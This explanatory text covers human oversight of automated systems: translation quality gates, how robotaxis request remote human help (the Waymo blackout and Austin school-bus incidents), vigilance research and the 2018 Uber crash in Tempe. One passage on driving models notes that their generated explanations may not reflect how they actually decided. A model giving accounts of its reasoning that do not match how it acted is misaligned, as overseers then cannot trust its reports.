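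Language models have since improved at judging single segments. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results from the 2026 WMT contest, which scored graders by a correlation where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.74, CometKiwi scored 0.43, and an old method that counts the short strings of letters a translation shares with a human reference scored 0.60. In 2025 that old method had beaten every general language model on single segments. WMT changed both the measure and the texts between the two contests, so comparing their results can't establish how much graders improved.

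Human disagreement limits how precise any of these figures can be. Tencent's team asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation typically varied by about 16 points out of 100. The team's automatic judge varied by about three points when it scored a translation ten times, and it agreed with an expert-revised standard on 60% of comparisons, against an average of 55% for the annotators. Consistency is useful in a gate because similar segments get similar treatment, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same error, such as misreading "esquisito" as "exquisite" every time.

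### A gate for a million segments

Sending only low-scoring translations to human reviewers can save a lot of work even if the automatic scores are often wrong. Suppose a travel site translates one million segments of hotel reviews, and 50,000 of them contain a serious error. The site can afford to have people read 100,000 segments, so it sends them the ones with the lowest scores, and 30,000 of those contain a serious error. The other 900,000 segments go online unread, and 20,000 of them, or 2.2%, contain a serious error.

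At 30 seconds per segment, the reviewers need 833 hours. If they spent the same time on randomly selected segments, they would find only 5,000 errors.

| What people read | Hours of review | Serious errors corrected | Serious errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 random segments | 833 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| The 100,000 with the lowest scores | 833 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
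| Everything | 8,333 | 50,000 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the table assumes that reviewers fix every serious error they read. The gate helps because 30% of the segments reviewers read then contain errors, up from 5%. Another 833 hours of review could remove at most 20,000 of the remaining errors, and probably far fewer, because the grader gave all the unreviewed segments better scores.

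The 2.2% is also an average across languages. If the grader is weak in Bhojpuri, most of the remaining errors might be in reviews translated into Bhojpuri, and the site's English-speaking managers would be unlikely to notice. The site couldn't find these errors from the scores, because it published those translations on the basis of their scores. It would have to pay people to read a random sample of the published translations. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 222 serious errors, enough to show which languages have the most.

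The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of the gate, because a gate that published everything would decide correctly on about 95% of the segments and catch no errors. WMT26 instead ranks entries with a correlation measure that gives no credit for putting every segment in the same class.

### When someone acts on a raw translation

The harm from a published translation error depends on how the reader acts on it. A guest who expects an exquisite breakfast because of a mistranslation will be disappointed, but in October 2017 a mistranslated greeting led to an arrest.

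A Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a *Haaretz* report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, also reports that the officers relied on the automatic translation and concluded that he was planning an attack.

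Police arrested a Palestinian man by mistake on suspicion of incitement and later released him. They confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the other details reported in *Haaretz* (Inquirer Technology, *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, 2017).

It is not clear why the software made this error, and Language Log found the published explanation puzzling. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced a move to neural translation that August, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the new system was to blame.

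Although the translation was automated, a person decided to make the arrest. If *Haaretz* is right, this was a clear case of over-reliance, because any officer who read Arabic could have caught the error in seconds. Facebook had no such chance. It was translating captions to help people follow each other's posts, where an occasional absurd sentence does little damage. A quality score would not have solved this, because it rates the translation regardless of who will read it. Some translation tools highlight doubtful words or translate the result back into the original language, but readers have to suspect a problem before they will use these features.

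### When the next reader is a machine

Software often reads translations too. *Hy-MT3* gives an example from video games, where the text contains formatting tags. If the translator damages a single tag, the game can crash.

Other effects build up slowly, because developers train new models on web text, some of which is machine translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, tried to find out how much. They took sentences from the web that earlier researchers had matched to translations in other languages and grouped the matches, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" would form one set. The resulting collection had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

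Of these translated sentences, 57.1% belonged to sets that covered three or more languages. In the original web data, only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had any translation, so the 57.1% does not apply to the web as a whole.

The study could not directly identify machine translations, so it used quality as a clue. Sentences in sets of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on a quality-estimation model than sentences with a single translation, and the pattern held in all eight language directions tested. People rarely pay for bad translations into eight languages, so machine translation is the likely explanation. The evidence is indirect because it relies on the kind of automatic grader that performs poorly on single segments, though averages over a million sentence pairs per direction are much more reliable.

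Languages with little text online were the most affected. In the ten languages with the most data, a translated sentence appeared in four languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web content in languages with little text online.

Much of this text was poor before anyone translated it. Among English sentences with versions in at least eight languages, 40% were conversation or opinion, compared with 22.5% of those with a single translation. Most of the conversation and opinion sentences the researchers sampled came from shallow articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers wrote the articles in English to earn advertising money, then machine-translated them to earn more.

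The tools that collect training data can make the problem worse. The earlier researchers had matched sentences across languages using LASER, a program that measures how close two sentences are in meaning. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER rated machine translations as about 2.8% closer to the source, on average, than professional human translations, so a developer who keeps only the highest-rated matches will tend to keep machine output. The team suggests filtering out text that looks machine-translated or that appears in many languages at once.

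Its web data dates from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made translation even easier. More recent evidence comes from Wikipedia, which has editions in over 340 languages. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). The volunteers know these editions well, but they did not give an exact count.

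For a language with few books or news sites online, Wikipedia can be a large part of what a model learns from. A bad translation there can teach the next model to make the same mistake, and someone may then use that model to write more articles. Editors who speak the language can break the cycle by correcting the drafts, but a small edition may have very few such editors. According to an extract from the same article posted by Pam (2025), Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it. He thought the edition had no chance of surviving otherwise.

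## How does a driverless car decide, and when does it ask a person?

A driverless taxi's onboard software makes the driving decisions because, unlike a translated hotel review, a taxi halfway through a left turn cannot wait for somebody to check it. People working remotely mostly answer questions that the software sends them.

### The driving loop

A driverless car senses its surroundings, predicts what everyone nearby will do, plans a path and controls the steering and brakes. It repeats this with new sensor readings, typically ten or more times a second.

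Waymo's taxis sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, they continuously compare the readings with detailed stored maps. This usually produces a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, often as several possibilities with a probability for each. The planner compares many possible paths, discards those that come too close to anything and picks the best of the rest. Control software turns that path into commands for the motor, steering and brakes.

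Suppose the taxi in Phoenix is waiting to turn left, and an oncoming car is 80 metres away at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), so it will arrive in about six seconds. The turn takes four seconds and the planner requires a margin of 1.5 seconds, so it chooses to go. A tenth of a second later, the sensors show the oncoming car speeding up, and the predicted arrival drops to five seconds. The planner cancels the turn and the taxi keeps waiting. At ten rounds a second, this loop runs 12,000 times in a twenty-minute ride, and the passenger notices almost none of them.

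In a modular system, a separate program handles each step and passes on its result in a form that engineers can read. If the taxi pulls out in front of a cyclist, investigators can check whether the sensors missed her, the system wrongly predicted that she would stop, or the planner accepted too small a gap. But each handover loses information. The list of objects might include the cyclist's position and speed but not that she has just looked over her shoulder, which a human driver would take as a sign that she is about to turn.

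An end-to-end system replaces this chain with one neural network, trained on recordings of driving to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. The network can use the cyclist's glance if glances helped predict what happened in the recordings. But it doesn't have to produce a list of objects or predictions that investigators could read, and retraining it to fix one mistake may change how it drives elsewhere. Kuaishou's engineers accepted a similar loss when they merged retrieval and ranking into one video recommender. Many developers compromise, for example by adding a separate program that can veto a dangerous path. Some also train driving models to generate explanations in words, though these may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

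### Who has to watch the road?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the system does and what it leaves to a person.

| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch constantly and be ready to take over |
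| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set limits and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

At Level 2 the driver monitors the car in real time, which only works if she keeps paying attention. Product names can obscure the need for that attention. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that Tesla sells private owners a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision. Tesla also runs a taxi service in Austin, Texas, which it describes as fully autonomous.

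Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, classes its taxis as Level 4. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, explains the term in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Level 4 car handles all driving and monitoring without human intervention, but only in certain areas or conditions. If something fails, the system is expected to make a safe stop by itself.

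Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. They can cover the streets a car may use, the weather, the time of day and its top speed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of each permit holder's limits. Regulators can also tighten them. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

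A car that cannot continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop at the roadside. The term does not specify how safe the place has to be. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or parks while it waits for help belongs in Level 4. If it pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car then depends on somebody to get it out of trouble.

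### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, U.S. Senator Markey asked seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles how they use remote assistance. In remote assistance, a distant human agent advises the car, which keeps control of the driving. In *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026), the company's head of government relations, compares these agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

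Waymo's letter describes the exchange in the most detail. When the car meets something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure, it sends a question, and it may do this even when it could confidently proceed. Software passes the question to an agent with the right training, who looks at the scene and replies, usually within seconds. The car checks the advice against its current sensor data and either follows or rejects it. The agent then returns to a pool to take the next question, probably from a different car.

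The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent, and Waymo says that cars resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent replies. Some questions have little to do with driving, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. In a harder case, an agent might suggest a path around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space and the agent proposed that it rejoin the traffic.

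Other companies divide the work a little differently. When a Motional car is stuck behind a blocked pick-up area, it stops and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row. Before a May Mobility car acts outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, an agent must approve the choice.

Waymo's arrangement is harder to classify because the car itself selects the few decisions that a person sees. Its agents don't approve decisions in general or monitor cars live in case something goes wrong. This saves a great deal of human attention, but it only works if the car can detect its own uncertainty. An agent might correct a taxi that mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, but the taxi won't request help if it has classified the bag as a rock with high confidence.

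A driverless car's questions to remote agents can reduce the need for later ones. Motional, for example, uses paths that agents have reviewed as training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, a drop Motional attributes in its letter to better lane changing and avoidance. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell.

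### Can the agents drive?

Six of the seven companies told the senator that their agents cannot drive a car remotely. Tesla allows it as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has built a narrower tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. The company says it has never used the tool outside training.

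Distance matters much more for driving than for advice because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo's median latency is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). At 250 milliseconds each way, a remote driver would see a child step into the road a quarter of a second late, and her braking command would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. Even if she reacted instantly, the car would travel almost seven metres in that time at 30 miles per hour, and about two metres at 10 miles per hour.

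Senator Markey's staff asked all seven companies for their latency and found no common standard.

| Company | What a remote person can do | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | 200 ms |
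| Tesla | Advise, change the path or drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise, with an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise or suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no such threshold for remote advice. It objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines partly because of the longer delay. However, an extra tenth of a second is a small part of a reply that takes several seconds, and the car is supposed to check the advice against current conditions before acting on it. The office also objects that these agents, about half of Waymo's total, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most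 complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

### How many cars does each agent support?

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. That comes to about 43 cars per agent, or some 340 miles of driving for every hour an agent works. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some are always parked, charging or under repair.

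The service has grown since then. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week across six cities in February. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that by September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone. According to a related headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo reportedly plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars, which implies that it had about 4,000 in October. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

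This is hard to check because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars get help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system drives, since the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point, but the senator had also asked how often human input changed what the vehicle was going to do. That figure would avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

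### The night the questions outran the agents

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the car requests confirmation from a human agent before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

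The clearest account of that day is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

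At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In one case the city waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond.

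Waymo reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, which adds up to at least 53 hours. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. The confirmation checks did not cause all the stops, because some cars were stuck in ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car after the rest, and the city counted at least 63 such cases.

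Most of the cars' decisions that day were probably sound. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days later. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" but no apparent software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

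Koopman's distinction is useful, but the software did contribute, because its design made the cars wait at a junction until an agent replied. Smith had said that this behaviour might not deserve the Level 4 label. It also weakens the general assurance in Waymo's letter to the senator that a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, since at a dark signal the car could decide to stay in the junction.

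CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the surge in requests and doesn't mention lost contact. Both explanations could be true, on different streets, but a surge could only have reached the agents if many of the cars were still connected.

### Why a small shortage makes a long queue

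A remote assistance system that normally works well can fall behind within minutes when many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose all 70 agents are available and each request takes 20 seconds, so together they can answer 210 requests a minute. They can keep up with 200 requests a minute, but if a blackout raises that to 333, the queue grows by 123 requests a minute. After five minutes, 615 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait almost three minutes for an answer.

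These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo didn't state in its filing how many requests came in or how long each took. The real shortage may have been worse, because the 70 agents serve every city and each can answer only the kinds of questions they have trained for.

The queue would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting at one junction cannot send a request from the next. Suppose the 333 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars that each meet a doubtful signal every three minutes while moving. The queue grows until about 370 cars, over a third of the fleet, are blocking junctions, each for about a minute and three-quarters. The 630 cars still moving then send only 210 requests a minute, which is exactly as many as the agents can answer.

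The problem is worse on real streets because a stopped car holds up the cars behind it. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others that night, so the order of answers may have mattered as much as their speed. A system that treats each car as a separate case might answer the fifth car in a line before the first, leaving the fifth still blocked. He also suspects that the industry generally has poor methods for sorting requests when there are too many.

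A company can shorten the queue by adding agents, cutting the number of questions or taking cars off the road. In this example it would need 111 agents, 41 more than it has, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require some backup of this kind, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If the software sent 40% fewer questions, agents would receive 200 a minute and the queue would disappear. Zoox told the senator that it takes cars off the road when its agents are too busy.

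Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars ask people questions. In its December blog post, it said it would give the cars more information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, it had set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dead signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there an explanation for the dark signals and makes them ask less often. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had also begun to sort problems by urgency. It refused to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

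The change saves time by replacing agents' checks of some individual junctions with a single human decision about a whole district. This makes sense if the cars were already right nearly every time, as Waymo's 7,000 crossings suggest. But Waymo has not published how often agents answered "no" to these requests, which would show how many mistakes the checks had prevented.

Waymo's cars caused gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that the controls that let emergency workers move the cars had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The gridlock suggests that preparing for a blackout did little to prepare the cars for crowds and closed streets. It doesn't show that the blackout fix failed, because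 dark signals are a different problem.

### When the agent was wrong

The other well-documented failure happened on an ordinary morning with no queue. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop on this undivided road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

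According to the NTSB, the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff argue that this case casts doubt on the promise. The case does show a gap in it. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors show a cyclist in the way. Here, the car had asked the agent for a fact because it could not settle the question itself, so it had little basis for overruling her answer. It could still have treated the two possible errors differently, since waiting needlessly behind a bus delays the car by a minute, while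 passing one wrongly can kill a child. A cautious design might ask for a second opinion before accepting a "no".

The senator's staff also ask whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated images because of latency. Waymo's overseas agents are in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan, so the company's policy on foreign licences is probably irrelevant. Latency is also an unlikely cause, because although a delay of 150 milliseconds could mislead an agent about a bus that was just folding in its stop arms, this bus's arms were still extended when the car drove past.

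It remains unclear why the agent said no. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, because the NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. The agent may have had a poor view or answered too quickly. Waymo scores its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to hurry. The company says it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining.

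In this case the human check made things worse, since the car had stopped correctly and could have stayed there legally. This doesn't justify dropping remote assistance, because the cases in which an agent prevented a mistake leave no police report or video. But bad advice cannot explain every incident, and an agent who waits for questions cannot stop a car that passes a bus without asking. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and a software defect that led to a recall in December 2025 could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March.

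## Can people who watch an automated system catch its mistakes?

The remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin knew where to look because the car had sent her a query about it. Someone monitoring a system live, such as a safety driver, has to notice mistakes that the system hasn't flagged, usually after a long run of good decisions.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War. British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which showed up as small blips on a radar screen. The radar observers were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "Clock Test", published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the rare double steps.

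According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, the volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, and at least half of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the subject, notes that urging them to pay special attention had no effect. A company that relies on reminders to stay alert is therefore using a method that failed in the first experiments.

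Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets the longer they watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a target from its background, start to want stronger evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while and daydream. Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about the first two explanations. A break might help a watcher who is tired or daydreaming, but wanting stronger evidence can be a sensible response when mistakes are rare.

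### Why a better system gets a worse watcher

Suppose a reviewer reads translated hotel reviews and each one leaves her more or less suspicious. On a numerical scale, her suspicion averages 0 for good translations and 3 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the groups overlap a little. She flags every translation above a cut-off. If missing an error is exactly as bad as flagging a good translation, she makes the fewest mistakes with this cut-off, where p is the share of translations that are faulty and ln is the natural logarithm:

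cut-off = 1.5 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 3

The cut-off rises as errors become rarer, because a suspicious-looking translation is then more likely to be a good one that merely reads oddly. The table shows the results when she checks 100,000 translations.

| Share that are faulty | Best cut-off | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good translations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 7,790 (78%) | 2,210 | 1,150 |
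| 1% | 3.0 | 487 (49%) | 513 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 21 (21%) | 79 | 7 |

Her chance of catching any given error falls from 78% to 21% as the translation system improves, even though she is equally skilled in every row and never gets tired. It would be a mistake to assume that she still catches 78% of errors with the best system. Readers are nevertheless much better off with that system, since only 79 errors get past her instead of 2,210.

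Real watchers behave similarly. The 2025 history describes a 1969 experiment in which people looked for a slightly enlarged disk in a row of six. When the researchers increased the proportion of rows with an enlarged disk from 2% to 36%, people caught a larger share of these disks and raised more false alarms.

An employer can change the result by changing how much a missed error counts relative to a false alarm. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer in the bottom row should lower her cut-off to about 2.3. She would then catch 77 of the 100 errors but also flag about 1,170 good translations. Her manager would have to accept about 15 false alarms for every error she caught, without pressing her to flag fewer translations.

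Another option is to plant known errors among the translations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent targets later did better, even when targets became rare. This is easy to do with text because a supervisor can remove the planted errors afterwards, but test cars on public roads can't be given false pedestrians to detect in the same way.

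### What the person has to do after noticing

A person who notices a fault may also have to take control, and a long period of only watching can weaken the skill this requires. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to handle emergencies. An experienced operator who adjusts a process by hand makes a few well-timed changes, and the process settles smoothly at its new level. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and overcorrect like a beginner. He then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy control.

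The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An emergency leaves no time for this and is likely to require unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill than average, despite having had less practice than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

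Her other objection is that a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because companies often install computers to weigh more factors than a person can, and more quickly. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This applies to all the systems described so far. For example, nobody could recalculate the sixty predictions that X makes about each post, but a user can see that a feed is full of spam.

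In three sets of experiments plotted in the 2025 history, people caught between about two-thirds and 85% of targets at the start, and between half and three-quarters after 80 to 120 minutes. That decline is serious, but Bainbridge goes too far in calling it "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults. But those experiments had about 30 targets an hour, while a good driving system might go months without making a dangerous mistake.

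She recommends alarms for rare events, regular practice on simulators or the real controls, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She thinks failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber did not follow that last piece of advice with its test cars in Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and video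 of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The sensors detect the woman, but the software never recognises her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | The last chance to stop in time by braking as hard as possible |
| 1.2 | The software works out that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for one second |
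| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 miles per hour |

The software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object without using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over if the danger was real. After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to if a crash was already unavoidable.

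The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. It lists the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

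Mackworth's volunteers tried to keep watching, whereas the Uber operator chose to watch television, so the Clock Test can't fully explain her behavior. But she had plenty of reason to expect an uneventful trip. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all. Other operators also broke the rule against phones. Uber caught 18 of them in the eleven months to February 2018, even though it seldom looked at the recordings from its cameras.

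Uber had also made the job harder by removing the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Using the tablet was a manual task, and it competed with watching the road, where the operator almost never had to intervene.

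Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency brakes, which Uber switched off while its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The brakes avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but independent track tests also found that the brakes could prevent such a crash or greatly reduce its force. Uber relied on a person to brake in an emergency, which Volvo's system could probably have done better.

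Uber restarted its tests nine months later with two operators in each car and Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. A new camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for several seconds and notified a supervisor.

Ordinary drivers have the same trouble with systems in their own cars. The NTSB also named inattention and over-reliance among the causes of two earlier crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention.

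### How quickly drivers take over

A window of 2 to 4 seconds leaves little time even for a driver who reacts promptly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier review of 25 studies in which drivers took about 3 seconds on average to take control after a warning or a critical event. The averages in those studies ranged from about 1 second to 15. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 3 seconds.

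Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies with 520 average take-over times to find out what affects how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal or no signal. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something else they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect.

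Some of the variation reflects how quickly drivers choose to act. In the earlier review, drivers who had 3 seconds before the automation reached its limit took 1.1 seconds on average to take over, while those who had 7 seconds took 3.0. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, people took almost 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. Drivers with a slow average may therefore have been able to react sooner. But Zhang and colleagues found that slower averages went with wider variation between drivers, so a designer who plans for the average driver will leave some people too little time.

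Almost all of the 129 studies used driving simulators, which probably makes drivers look better at taking over than they are. People responded faster if they had already been through one take-over in the same experiment. A participant who has just seen the automation fail expects another failure, but a commuter may have gone all year without one.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of take-overs by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They excluded cases in which drivers simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. Among those that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. This is good evidence that people step in without waiting for the system to switch off, although the order of events is partly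 explained by the fact that pressing the brake often switches it off.

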